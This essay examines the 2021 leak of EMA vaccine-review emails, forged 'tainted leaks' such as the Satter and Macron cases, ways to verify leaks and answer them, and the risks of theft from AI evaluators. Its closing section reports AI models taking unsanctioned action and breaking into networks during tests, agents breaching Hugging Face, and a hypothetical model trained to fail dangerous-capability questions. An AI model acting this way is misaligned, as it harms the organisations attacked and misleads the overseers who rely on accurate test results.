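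An mRNA integrity well below 100 per cent is not a sign of fraud. Daan Crommelin, a professor of biopharmaceutics, told the BMJ that the figure is typically close to 100 per cent for conventional small-molecule drugs, but that experience with mRNA was limited. He and his colleagues had also written that even minor damage anywhere along an mRNA strand can stop a cell from using it properly.

### What the emails showed

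On 23 November 2020, a senior EMA official wrote that RNA integrity had fallen from around 78 per cent in the clinical batches to 55 per cent in the proposed commercial ones. The cause was unknown, and the effect on safety and efficacy was "yet to be defined", according to Tinari. A 30-microgram dose would contain about 23 micrograms of intact RNA at 78 per cent integrity and between 16 and 17 at 55 per cent, or about 30 per cent less.

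Patnaik and Hordijk report somewhat different figures from the same leak. They give 69 to 81 per cent for the vaccine used in the trials, and an average of 59 per cent for the first commercial samples, with some as low as 51. The two accounts may draw on different documents or batches, but both describe a large drop. The figure of "about 55 per cent" describes some early batches, not the vaccine in general.

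The official also wrote that more laboratory data might be enough to resolve the problem, or the company might need further clinical studies, which could have delayed approval. The official added that it was "difficult to make any projections".

Two days later, the writer of another email passed on news from an unnamed source in the United States that the latest lots were "back at around 70-75%". The writer was "cautiously optimistic" that more data could settle the matter.

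EMA's public *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021) lists three "major objections", which block authorisation until the company resolves them. They concerned whether some manufacturing and testing sites had shown that they met the required standards, whether the commercial vaccine was comparable with the one used in the trials, and the lack of validation data from the commercial site. The fall in integrity was part of the comparability objection. Tinari writes that EMA responded to the manufacturing problems with two major objections. According to pharmaphorum, both concerned the difference between clinical and commercial batches, but EMA's report does not support this.

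### What they did not show

The emails date from November, so they don't show how EMA reached its decision in December. According to EMA's report, the company gave an oral explanation at an online meeting of experts on 16 December, and further expert meetings followed before the vaccine was authorised on 21 December.

The emails also don't show that any patient received a vaccine with 55 per cent intact mRNA, or that such a vaccine would have been unsafe or ineffective. The official had written that the effects on safety and efficacy were still to be defined. Steve Pascolo, an mRNA researcher at the University Hospital of Zurich, told Patnaik and Hordijk that he saw no serious issue, partly because one microgram of RNA had produced immune responses in BioNTech's early trials. That result makes a collapse in efficacy at 55 per cent unlikely. But an immune response is not the same as protection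 from disease, and the main trial had not tested batches with so little intact mRNA, so regulators had good reason to ask for a correction.

*mRNA vaccines*, a review of quality and immune response, cites mouse studies in which full-length mRNA produced antibody levels five to seven times higher than fragmented mRNA. That difference doesn't directly apply to the early commercial batches, because more than half of their RNA was intact on average.

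### How regulators say the problem was solved

Tinari found it unclear how EMA's concerns had been satisfied, and Pfizer would not tell the BMJ what had caused the drop in integrity. EMA's public report gives much of the answer. The company made the trial vaccine with one process, then introduced another for commercial production, with larger batches, a different kind of DNA template and different purification steps. Integrity fell in the first batches from the new process.

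The cause appears to have been a shortage of ATP and CTP, two of the building blocks of RNA. The company had thought it was supplying more than enough of both, but further production and small-scale experiments showed that they could run out. When it added more, integrity rose to levels closer to those of the trial vaccine. Most of the fragments the company examined seemed to have the cap but not the tail, as one would expect if copying had started normally and stopped too early because of the shortage.

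Health Canada, which had worked with EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on the question, told the BMJ that the changes had brought mRNA integrity into line with the trial batches. The three agencies then had no concern about it. EMA was a little more cautious in its report, writing that commercial batches still had "somewhat higher levels" of truncated or modified mRNA than the trial batches, and that nobody had fully characterised these fragments.

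EMA still considered the safety risk low. The trial vaccine had contained similar fragments and had an acceptable safety record, and there would probably be too little of any unintended protein to provoke an immune response. Tinari notes that EMA gave the BMJ a similar answer about safety but did not comment on how truncated mRNA might affect efficacy.

Because the data were incomplete, EMA authorised the vaccine on condition that the company study the fragments, including any proteins they might produce, and that the integrity limits be reviewed as more data came in. Both tasks were due in July 2021. EMA's *Assessment report on the annual renewal of the conditional marketing authorisation* (2021) shows that the company submitted its data on 2 August and that EMA was still assessing them in October, when it asked for more information. EMA listed both obligations as "not fulfilled" but described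 the company's compliance as satisfactory. The large drop in integrity was therefore resolved before approval, but some questions about the fragments were still open.

### Was the leak misleading, or in the public interest?

The titles are the clearest evidence that someone meant to mislead, because they allege fraud while the emails show a regulator finding a problem and demanding an explanation. Someone also made the effort to gather material from several mailboxes. According to Mezher, the privacy and security researcher Lukasz Olejnik thought the manipulation suggested an actor who wanted to discourage vaccination by discrediting the review. Jean-Michel Doan of the French security company Sekoia told Patnaik and Hordijk that stealing and then leaking data resembled earlier Russian operations, including the leak of files from the World Anti-Doping Agency.

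The same journalists asked whether opponents of vaccination could have been responsible. Mirko Gatto, head of Yarix, thought this was possible but unlikely, because they would want the largest possible audience and would use Twitter rather than a dark web marketplace. But someone also sent the files directly to journalists and academics, which weakens his argument.

The leaked package included the email of 25 November, which reported that integrity had recovered, so if the perpetrators meant to hide the favourable evidence, they did it badly. They may have expected most people to read only the titles, or they may not have understood the technical emails themselves.

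The leak also drew attention to information that outsiders could not get by asking. The BMJ asked regulators and companies what percentage of intact mRNA they considered acceptable, and Tinari reports that none gave a figure. The British regulator said the limits were commercially confidential. The FDA referred the journal to documents that did not contain the number, and then to Pfizer. Pfizer declined to give its target, Moderna answered none of the questions, and CureVac said it was too early for details.

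Pfizer said in Fierce Pharma's *Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine faced EMA manufacturing concerns ahead of emergency nod* that such discussions were a normal part of a review, and that an official laboratory in Germany tested every batch for the European market in addition to the company's own tests. Two rounds of testing make it less likely that a substandard batch gets through. But they only show that a batch meets the agreed limit, and an outsider who doesn't know the limit can't judge whether it is strict enough.

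Barbara Mintzes, who researches drug regulation at the University of Sydney, asked Patnaik and Hordijk why the production problems had become public only through a leak. Her complaint is partly right. EMA had published its assessment report on 23 December, about a week before the earliest reported forum posts. Anyone could have read in it that integrity had fallen and that the company had adjusted its process, and the corrections EMA has listed since then concern other passages. But the information was scattered through a 140-page technical report, without the percentages, and it appeared only after the decision.

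Brook Baker, a law professor at Northeastern University, argued that regulators should publish more of their assessments and of what companies submit, and praised the FDA for broadcasting its review meetings. Open meetings would have made it harder to present ordinary doubts as a cover-up. But they might not have answered the BMJ's question, since the FDA also kept the acceptable percentage confidential. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because detailed limits can help a competitor copy a process. Regulators can still release some manufacturing material later. In 2022, Australia's regulator responded to a freedom-of-information request by publishing part of the company's file on whether different factories produced comparable vaccine (TGA, 2022).

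The emails about political pressure also fall short of what the titles alleged. They are good evidence that officials felt pressure, but they don't show that EMA lowered its standards. On 19 November, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the Commission, announced that EMA could approve two vaccines before the end of the year. The next day, an EMA official wrote that both still had issues, and doubted whether EMA could settle them in time without weakening the review. EMA and the Commission both denied that politics had influenced the decision. EMA authorised the vaccine later than the British and American regulators, after asking for and receiving more data.

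### Effect on public trust

No study appears to have measured how the leak affected trust in vaccines. CCDCOE writes that the documents "could have affected" trust and encouraged opposition to vaccines, but cites no survey or other measurement. It also says the attack did not affect the vaccine rollout.

Later surveys can't show whether the leak affected vaccine hesitancy. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* uses answers from more than 35,000 people in 28 European countries, collected between 12 February and 28 March 2021. Hesitancy grew steadily during the early rollout, but the interviews began a month after EMA had confirmed the leak, so they can't be compared with the weeks before it. By then people were also hearing about possible side effects, and in March many countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots. The researchers found that even this controversy contributed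 relatively little to overall hesitancy. The leak received much less attention, so its effect would probably be hard to detect in such data.

*Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* uses survey data to look for a sudden change in attitudes when EMA issued its statement supporting the AstraZeneca vaccine on 18 March 2021. If a suitable survey had been running in January, researchers could have applied the same method to the statements of 15 and 25 January, and might have learned whether the word "manipulated" reassured people or worried them.

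The leaked figures were still being cited after the news coverage ended. *Toxicological Vulnerabilities and Emerging Safety Signals in Modified mRNA Vaccine Technology*, a review critical of mRNA vaccines, cites the fall from about 78 to 55 per cent as a quality-control problem. The passage does not mention that later lots had recovered to 70–75 per cent, although the BMJ had reported the fall and the recovery in the same article.

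## How to test a leaked document and how an institution can answer

The people who leaked EMA's emails added titles and combined material from several mailboxes, but EMA has not said that they reworded any email. Other leakers have rewritten stolen documents or mixed forgeries in with them. Anyone judging or answering a leak needs to find out which of these happened, because each calls for different checks and a different reply.

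### What leakers do to documents

| What the leaker does | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes documents whole | UK–US trade papers, 2019 | Readers may mistake a negotiating position or a draft for a decision |
| Selects and reframes them | EMA emails, 2021 | Titles and omissions change what genuine text seems to mean |
| Edits them | Report by the journalist David Satter, 2016 | False passages appear under a real author's name |
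| Mixes them with fakes | Macron campaign emails, 2017 | Genuine documents make the forgeries around them look real |

Based on EMA's account, its leak belongs in the second row. The leak would move to the third row if someone showed that the leakers had changed figures in the reports or slides. The term "tainted leak" clearly fits the last two rows.

One leak can fit several rows. The Macron files included forgeries, but also a misleadingly named folder of genuine old documents. Some forgers don't steal anything. Two days before the Macron leak, an anonymous user posted two fake documents about an offshore bank account on the message board 4chan, and journalists and researchers soon debunked them. Forgers who have stolen real private material are in a stronger position because, as CSIS's *The Macron Leaks* points out, it gives them credibility.

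### The report stolen from David Satter

David Satter is an American journalist and a critic of the Russian government, which banned him from the country in 2013. On 5 October 2016, he received an email that looked like a Google security warning, saying that someone had his password and offering a button to change it. Two days later, a second email repeated the warning, and Satter clicked the button and typed his password into a false Google login page. He had temporarily switched off two-step verification, so the attackers needed only his password. Google's records show a login from a Romanian internet address shortly afterwards. The server at that address also hosted the false page, and it probably downloaded his emails automatically.

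On 22 October, CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacktivist group, published some of Satter's documents. Satter gave the originals to researchers, who compared the two sets in Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017). Several documents had no visible changes, but someone had heavily edited another. It was Satter's report to the National Endowment for Democracy, an American grant-maker, about an investigative reporting project at Radio Liberty, a US government-funded broadcaster.

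The original listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty, on history, economics and politics. The leaked version added ten more, almost all of them real articles from other outlets. Most of the additions were about corruption and wealth among people close to Vladimir Putin. The forger repeatedly inserted work by Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician and anti-corruption campaigner.

The forger also had to remove or change whatever contradicted the longer list. They deleted mentions of Radio Liberty and a note about a translator, and changed the dates and the number of articles to fit. They also cut a clause about the risks of writing "without the protection of a full time job", perhaps because it referred to Radio Liberty, or perhaps to make the work look more secretive.

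These edits turned a report on one broadcaster's project into apparent evidence that Satter was paying Russian journalists and activists to attack the government. An ordinary fact-check could easily have missed this, because most of the added articles existed and only the claim that Satter's project had supported them was false.

The Russian state outlets RIA Novosti and Sputnik quoted people who called the document proof that the CIA was trying to start a "colour revolution", a popular uprising like those that had toppled governments in other former Soviet states. Other Russian-language outlets claimed that Satter had ordered the articles by Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation. The forgery harmed people who could not defend themselves by producing the original, because they had never had it.

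One addition described an article that the Russian newspaper Vedomosti would supposedly publish on 24 or 25 October, after the leak. Citizen Lab wrote that this "strongly suggests" the forger knew about the article in advance, perhaps from surveillance of journalists, but it could not find a published article matching the description. The forger may have invented the article, so the surveillance theory is weak.

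CyberBerkut had published similar forgeries in November 2015, using documents from the Open Society Foundations, a US-based grant-maker. Someone had added Navalny's foundation to a budget, a funding strategy and a paper on Russia's law on non-governmental organisations, making small mistakes such as putting a dollar amount in the column for approval dates. Better evidence came when another leak site, DC Leaks, released the same documents without the additions. The magazine Foreign Policy compared the two versions, and Citizen Lab confirmed the magazine's findings with originals from the foundations' IT staff.

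### How Citizen Lab found 218 targets

The links in Satter's phishing emails went through Tiny.cc, which replaces long web addresses with short codes. Citizen Lab discovered that Tiny.cc issued its codes in sequence, counting through 26 letters and 10 digits and changing the first character fastest. For example, cj87iy comes right after bj87iy, and bk87iy comes 36 places after bj87iy. Codes close together in the sequence date from about the same time.

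The researchers tried about 4,000 codes adjacent to each of the two that Satter had received, and found 25 phishing links. They then searched around a June 2016 link sent to a journalist at the investigative website Bellingcat, and found 198 more. The links contained the targets' encoded email addresses so that the false login page could display them, much as the login window in the Haier emails did. The researchers used these addresses to identify about 85 per cent of the 218 different targets.

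The targets had ties to at least 39 countries. They included a former Russian prime minister, government ministers, ambassadors, military officers and oil executives. About a fifth came from civil society, and more than half of those were journalists. The phishing links show whom the attackers tried to deceive, but not how many people gave up a password.

One reason to suspect the Russian government is that almost all the targets worked on matters it cared about. The attackers also encoded their links the same way as those who phished Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in March 2016. Some of their web addresses closely resembled ones that security companies had connected with APT28, a group associated with Russian military intelligence. (APT29, which three governments accused of targeting vaccine developers, is a different group.) Citizen Lab also found one code that was 305 places from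 its neighbour, when the average gap was 8.2. It looked like a test by the attackers, and the email account it targeted had previously been used to register a web address linked to suspected APT28 activity.

All of this evidence concerns the phishing. Citizen Lab could not establish how the report got from Satter's mailbox to CyberBerkut, or who edited it. Criminals sometimes work for Russian agencies, and several groups can break into the same account without knowing about one another. Citizen Lab called its evidence of Russian government sponsorship strong but circumstantial, which seems fair for the phishing campaign but slightly too strong for the forgery.

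### Anti-doping records, campaign emails and trade papers

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) also suspected that someone had altered its stolen records, but it did not publicly identify the changes. In August and September 2016, intruders used stolen login details to enter an account WADA had set up for the Rio Olympics. They published athletes' therapeutic use exemptions, which allow an athlete to take an otherwise prohibited drug for a medical condition. In a statement included in the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach* (2016), WADA warned that not all of the published data matched its database and asked the people affected to report errors.

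Two years later, US prosecutors charged seven Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence* alleges that the conspirators modified some WADA documents, exposed private information on about 250 athletes and contacted about 186 reporters. It doesn't identify the altered documents either. WADA had a good reason not to correct individual records publicly, since doing so could disclose an athlete's real medical history. But without corrections, readers could not tell which athletes the leak had misrepresented.

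The warning came much faster in the Macron case. On the evening of 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of France's presidential election, someone published 15 gigabytes of data stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Within about four hours, the campaign announced that the leakers had added many fakes to authentic documents. *The “Macron Leaks” Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019) reports that the campaign made this announcement four minutes before the legal ban on campaigning began. A journalist who investigated the files for a year estimated that about 80 per cent were genuine.

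Some forgeries were clumsy. The Intercept (2017) describes a receipt for illegal drugs that an elderly politician had supposedly ordered to his parliamentary office under his own name. A folder named "Macron_201705" held documents from 2002, although its name suggested new material from May 2017. The documents were about a SIM card manufacturer and a businessman and had no connection to Macron, who was a student in 2002. People on Twitter still used the folder to suggest that he was arming Islamic State.

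Macron's campaign had also planted false documents and login details to waste the hackers' time. One of his colleagues later admitted that the obvious fakes had let the campaign pass off real emails as forgeries, including one in which a manager discussed laying off as many employees as possible after the election. The warning about fakes was true, but the campaign also used it to discredit real emails.

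The UK–US trade papers seem to have been entirely genuine. An account called Gregoratior posted the unredacted records of trade talks on Reddit in autumn 2019. Links to them also appeared on 4chan on 23 October, according to the BBC's *General election 2019*. During that year's election campaign, the Labour Party presented them as evidence of a plot against the National Health Service. Nimmo (2019), in *UK Trade Leaks*, found that the accounts spread the papers in much the same way as Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, but the similarities weren't enough to prove that the same people were responsible. Reddit was more confident and suspended 61 accounts, The Moscow Times (2019) reported.

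Secondary Infektion usually relied on forged documents, often obvious ones, according to another article in the BBC's *General election 2019* coverage. But a journalist who dismissed the trade papers as forgeries because of who seemed to be spreading them would have been wrong. Investigators have to establish separately who released a document and whether it is real.

### Checking a leaked document

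Nobody can check nearly 900 pages, the size of the EMA leak, in a day. An examiner can save time by writing down the accusation the leak seems to support and starting with the few pages that accusation depends on. The examiner also needs to record where each copy came from, because several versions may be circulating, and to work on a duplicate so that opening a file doesn't change the original.

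#### Compare it with the original

The institution should extract the text from both versions and use software to mark every difference, including changes to dates, totals and names. A person reading Satter's report might have noticed the new articles but missed the deleted note about a translator. Examiners without the original can look for another copy, such as one held by a recipient or published in a different leak. Signs of clumsy editing, such as the dollar amount in the date column, are useful clues, but genuine documents contain mistakes too.

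A match between a leaked file and the institution's copy is good evidence only if nobody has altered that copy. In 2015, James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, warned that attackers would increasingly change data instead of just stealing it, according to CyberScoop. If the intruders could write to the institution's files, the examiner should compare the leaked file with a backup from before the break-in. Failure to find an original is weak evidence of forgery, because the leaked file may be an old draft or a deleted message.

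#### Check the email signatures

Many mail servers sign outgoing messages using a system called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending organisation keeps a private key, a secret number, on its server and publishes a matching public key on the internet. The server uses the private key to calculate a signature from the body of the message and selected details, such as the sender and subject:

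signature = Sign(private key, message)

Anyone can then use the public key to test the message against its signature:

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

Changing even one word of the signed text normally makes the DKIM check fail. The signature usually covers attachments too, because they are part of the message body. A passed check is strong evidence that the organisation's server sent this exact text. WikiLeaks relied on DKIM when it published 21,075 emails from the Macron leak in July 2017 and called them "verified".

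The signature doesn't show which person sent the message, because an intruder in someone's mailbox can send a false message that the server will sign as usual. It also doesn't show that the message is true or that the leaker chose a fair sample. Someone could publish 20 validly signed emails about a problem and leave out the 21st, which reported that the problem had been solved.

An invalid or missing signature doesn't prove that an email is fake, because mailing lists and security filters can alter a message on its way, organisations replace their keys, and many never sign internal emails. The test also needs the original message file, so it can't be done on screenshots, which is how at least some of the EMA emails appeared.

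#### Examine the file's metadata

Metadata is information stored with a file, such as its author, its creation date and the software that produced it. The spreadsheets in the Macron leak contained metadata in Cyrillic, including the name of a person who had apparently edited them last. The Bulgarian investigative site Bivol examined the two forged bank documents and found that someone had scanned both on expensive professional machines and last modified them on the morning of the day they appeared.

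These details suggest where to look next, but anyone can change them. The Russian name could be a hacker's mistake or a false trail. Ordinary use also alters metadata, for example when an employee opens an old report and saves it again. Leakers can also withhold the original files' metadata by publishing only pictures of the documents, as CyberBerkut did with Satter's report.

#### Ask the people named

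The examiner should contact the sender and the recipients separately, by phone or in person, since the intruders may still be reading their email. It helps to ask what they remember of the message before showing them the leaked version, because seeing it could influence their memory. A recipient's own copy is better evidence than anyone's memory.

People have reasons to deny an embarrassing email, and honest people forget what they wrote. Some of the people named in a leaked document may know very little about its contents. Navalny, for example, could say that Satter had not paid him, but he could not say what Satter's report had originally contained.

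#### Look for missing context

The examiner should read the messages before and after the leaked one, open any attachments, and find out what the institution eventually decided. In the EMA leak, for example, someone who read the email about the fall in mRNA integrity but not the email two days later reporting a recovery would get a much worse impression of the vaccine.

Outsiders can rarely complete this check because they don't know what the leaker left out. They can ask the institution for the rest of a conversation and should report any refusal.

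| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original | Exactly which words or figures differ | That the original is reliable or the selection fair |
| DKIM signature | That the organisation's server sent this text | Who wrote it, whether it is true, what the leaker omitted |
| Metadata | Inconsistent dates, possible authors and software | Who really made or edited the file |
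| Questions to those named | Independent copies, errors that only they would notice | The truth, if they have forgotten or have reason to lie |
| Search for context | Whether other documents change the meaning | That nothing else is missing |

### How an institution can reply

An institution can stay silent, say in general terms that the leak is unreliable, name the altered passages, or publish the originals. It usually has to choose before it has finished checking the leaked document.

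Staying silent discloses nothing and does no harm at first. It is sensible when hardly anyone has noticed a leak, because a denial could bring it more readers. One of the Macron campaign's lawyers thought that overreacting would have given the leak exaggerated importance. But once a story has spread, people may take silence as confirmation. The UK's Cabinet Office declined to comment on whether the trade papers were authentic, and a Labour spokesman pointed out that neither government had denied that they were. In July 2020, seven months after the vote, the British government said that Russian actors had almost certainly tried to interfere in the election by promoting leaked government documents, which in effect confirmed that the papers were real.

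A general denial is almost as fast, and it protects confidential material. Macron's campaign had little time for anything else. But a medicines regulator will need the public to believe its statements for years afterwards. If it implies that a whole leak is false and a journalist then verifies one damaging email, readers may stop believing its other corrections. Planting decoys would be even worse, because the regulator's staff and the companies it supervises have to rely on its files. Even a careful statement can be too vague, as EMA found when news outlets took "manipulated" to mean that someone had falsified vaccine data.

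Naming the altered passages gives reporters something they can check. The institution could say that a heading on one page is false, or that a screenshot joins messages from two mailboxes. This takes longer, and readers will assume that everything the institution did not dispute is genuine. Naming the passages can also give away secrets. If a regulator says that a manufacturing limit in the leak is wrong, a competitor learns that the real limit is different.

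Publishing the originals is the most convincing reply, but it is often impractical. Citizen Lab notes that victims may be unable, unwilling or forbidden to release them. EMA's files, for example, contain companies' trade secrets and the names of EMA staff. A sceptic could also suspect the institution of editing the copy it publishes. If the document is an email that a company also received, the company could confirm the text, though it may share the regulator's interest in a favourable result.

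| Reply | Speed | Cost to confidentiality | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Immediate | None | Low once the leak has spread |
| General denial | Hours | Very low | Depends entirely on the institution's reputation |
| Naming altered passages | Days, if originals are to hand | Moderate: implicitly confirms the rest | High if outsiders can check some of them |
| Publishing originals | Days to months, with legal review | High | Highest, especially if someone else holds a copy |

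An institution can avoid some of these drawbacks by showing the originals to an independent examiner in confidence, as Satter and the Open Society Foundations did with Citizen Lab. Satter's vindication came seven months after the leak, too late for most news coverage. A regulator could choose an examiner and agree on confidentiality terms before any leak occurs. It could also regularly deposit digital fingerprints of important files with an outside body. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. The regulator could later use it to show that a document hasn't changed since before the leak, without having revealed the contents to the outside body.

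A regulator can also reply in stages. Within hours, it could confirm the theft, say that some of the material appears genuine, and promise a date for its next statement. Within a day or two, it could answer the main accusation. EMA, for example, could have said that the emails were real, that the titles were not EMA's, and that the company had corrected the fall in mRNA integrity before approval. The regulator could then list altered or misleading passages as the comparison progressed.

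France's electoral commission asked the media not to report the contents of the Macron leak, and most traditional outlets waited until after the vote. Le Monde said it would publish any revelations once it had investigated them. Jeangène Vilmer warns that such measures are specific to elections. Reporters covering a leak from a regulator have no vote to wait for, so the regulator would do better to put them in touch with someone who can answer questions about particular pages.

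### Do warnings change what people believe?

Macron won with 66.1 per cent of the vote, but nobody can separate the effect of his campaign's warning from the other factors that may have helped him. He had been polling 20 to 25 percentage points ahead of Marine Le Pen, and the leak contained nothing incriminating. Ben Nimmo also told DW that the leak was too big for Macron's opponents to analyse in time. Overnight criticism of the leak on Twitter may have helped too.

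An institution need not avoid correcting a false claim for fear of making people believe it more, although a correction can still publicise an obscure leak. Citizen Lab cites research suggesting that a direct refutation can help a rumour spread, because repeating a claim makes it feel familiar, but later experiments make this less worrying. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), corrected false or misleading political claims on 52 issues and found no issue on which the correction made people believe the claim more.

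False warnings can also work. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested how Americans responded when politicians dismissed true stories about their own scandals as misinformation. The politicians gained support when the story was in writing, but generally not when there was video. Leaked emails are written evidence, so an institution may be able to dismiss a genuine leak successfully, at least for a while. Journalists therefore have good reason to ask which passages are false before they repeat a general warning. The experiments concerned politicians, however, and people might respond differently to a regulator.

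AI-made video may be harder to counter. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fabricated confession and warned some of them that it was fake. The video still influenced many people's judgements of guilt, including some who believed the warning. A forged recording of a regulator admitting to a cover-up could therefore do damage even after a prompt, accurate denial.

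Forgers have already combined AI with supposed leaks. Particle News, a news aggregator, describes a campaign against Macron that used an AI-dubbed video and doctored screenshots of emails made to look like part of the US Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. French officials said the real files contained none of those emails. Anyone could check this because the department had released its files, but the public could not search a regulator's confidential correspondence.

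## What AI evaluators and government testing bodies hold, and who has targeted them

An AI evaluator may hold confidential material from several competing developers, as EMA did when it reviewed four rival vaccines at once. A thief could pass this material to a competitor or edit it to make the tests look dishonest. But much of what an evaluator holds is unlike a vaccine application, and no state is publicly known to have breached an evaluator.

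### How outsiders test a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and tries to get around their safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Private evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own, and Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for developers.

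In a typical test, the developer gives the evaluator a secret key to access the model over the internet. The evaluator's software sends the model a task and records what the model does. Analysts repeat the test many times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. They score the results and write a report, and the developer often sees a draft before publication.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity test 122 times on seven models, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The models had to complete a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a cyber range, a controlled network built to resemble a real organisation's. AISI tested them without their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block requests for help with hacking, to measure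 what the models could do without them.

A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, normally stay on the developer's computers during an evaluation. Evaluators run some models themselves, but mostly ones whose weights the developer has already published, so a thief could download them without breaking into the evaluator's systems.

### What a thief could find

The holdings described here are inferred from the work these bodies do, and few of them will hold everything.

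A key to an unreleased model is probably the most valuable thing an evaluator holds. The British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and such early access has since become common. A competitor with a stolen key could find out how good the next model was and plan its own release accordingly. It could also collect large numbers of the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The White House and several AI companies have accused China of distilling American models. But distillation takes many queries, and the developer might notice a sudden jump in the use of a key issued for testing.

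If the stolen key gives access to a version of the model without safeguards, the thief can also use it to cause harm. AISI switches off the filters to learn what a criminal could do after defeating them, so a criminal who stole AISI's access would not have to defeat them.

Evaluators also know about weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed. Many of these are jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests to get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that an evaluator found before release may still work on the released model, and sometimes on a competitor's. An attacker could use it until the developer blocks it. Blocking a jailbreak can take longer than fixing an ordinary software flaw, because a small change of wording may get around the new block.

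Private test questions are worth stealing because a model can be trained on them. Suppose a model can really solve a share *p* of the questions, and someone has trained it on the answers to a share *q* of them. If it remembers all of those answers, then:

measured score = q + (1 − q) × p

A model that can solve 40 per cent of a test's questions would score 58 per cent if it had seen 30 per cent of them and learned the answers. A developer might welcome the higher score on a mathematics test, but on a test of dangerous capabilities it would have a reason to train the model to fail the questions it recognised. The model would then score 28 per cent and look safer than it was. The evaluator might not discover either problem until it wrote new questions.

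Draft findings can be sensitive even when the evaluator intends to publish them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI found two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network by themselves. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Anyone who had read AISI's draft would have known before those organisations did which models could carry out such an attack.

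Some evaluators also investigate failures inside AI developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, independently reviewed the incident. Their report covered about 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. If reviewers keep copies of such material, anyone who steals them could learn how the developer's internal systems are arranged and where its controls failed.

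Finally, evaluators correspond with several developers at once. Irregular, for instance, has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Its emails with each company could include release dates, complaints about results and arguments over what to publish.

### How far the comparison with EMA holds

| What an evaluator may hold | Nearest equivalent at EMA | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an unreleased model | Application for an unapproved vaccine | The developer can cancel a key; nobody can recall a copied document |
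| Unfixed weaknesses | Open objections to a vaccine | An attacker can use a jailbreak directly; an objection mainly helps a competitor or propagandist |
| Private test questions | Requirements for evidence | EMA publishes most of its requirements, and its review doesn't depend on surprise |
| Draft findings and staff emails | Draft assessments and staff emails | Few evaluators can block a product, so the drafts reveal less about its prospects |
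| Records of a developer's incidents | Inspection reports on factories | The records may help someone break into the developer itself |
| Correspondence with competing developers | Files of competing vaccine makers | The evaluator usually learns much less about how the product is made |

The last row matters most to a commercial spy. EMA had to examine how Pfizer and BioNTech made their vaccine, but an evaluator can test what a model does without knowing how the developer trained it. A thief who wants to build a similar model would therefore learn less from an evaluator's files than a rival vaccine maker could have learned from EMA's.

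Model weights have no good equivalent in the vaccine cases. Someone who steals them has the finished model and needs only enough computers to run it, whereas a competitor with a stolen manufacturing specification still needs a factory, raw materials and trained staff. Most evaluators never receive the weights, so a break-in at one would not normally give the thief the whole model. A developer that did hand over its weights would be taking a greater risk than any vaccine company took with EMA.

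The comparison works best for staff emails. An AISI analyst might write that a model had completed an attack, and a colleague might reply two days later that the test had contained an error. Someone could publish only the first message and claim that AISI had hidden a danger, or publish only the second and claim that it had explained one away. Like the EMA leakers, they would not have to invent any emails to create a false impression.

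AISI would also find it hard to answer such a leak in full. To show that a leaked jailbreak was false or no longer worked, it might have to reveal which others still work. Publishing the original test questions in response would spoil the test.

### More evaluators, with closer access

The UK and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. A year later, an international network of such bodies had ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union. Members differ widely in staff and access, and some had barely begun testing by then, so a thief could find a key to an unreleased model at fewer than ten of them.

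These bodies first got access to models through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, for example, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Developers could refuse or limit such access, and to some extent still can, but new commitments and laws are making outside scrutiny more routine.

#### Embedded evaluators

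An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can follow a model's training and internal use, instead of receiving a nearly finished model to test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators for the industry in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his own company to having them. The blogger thezvi notes in *What Also Happened* that OpenAI has pledged to do the same. Both commitments are voluntary, and their effect on security will depend on the arrangements each company makes.

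Embedding evaluators at a developer could reduce how much material leaves the company, because they can read documents on its computers. But they would see more than they do now, perhaps including plans, security reports and disagreements among staff. An attacker might find it easier to deceive or recruit one of them than to break into the developer's network. The evaluators' employer would also receive their notes and conclusions, which may interest an attacker most.

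#### State laws in California and Illinois

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The office therefore holds confidential material about several competing AI companies. SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

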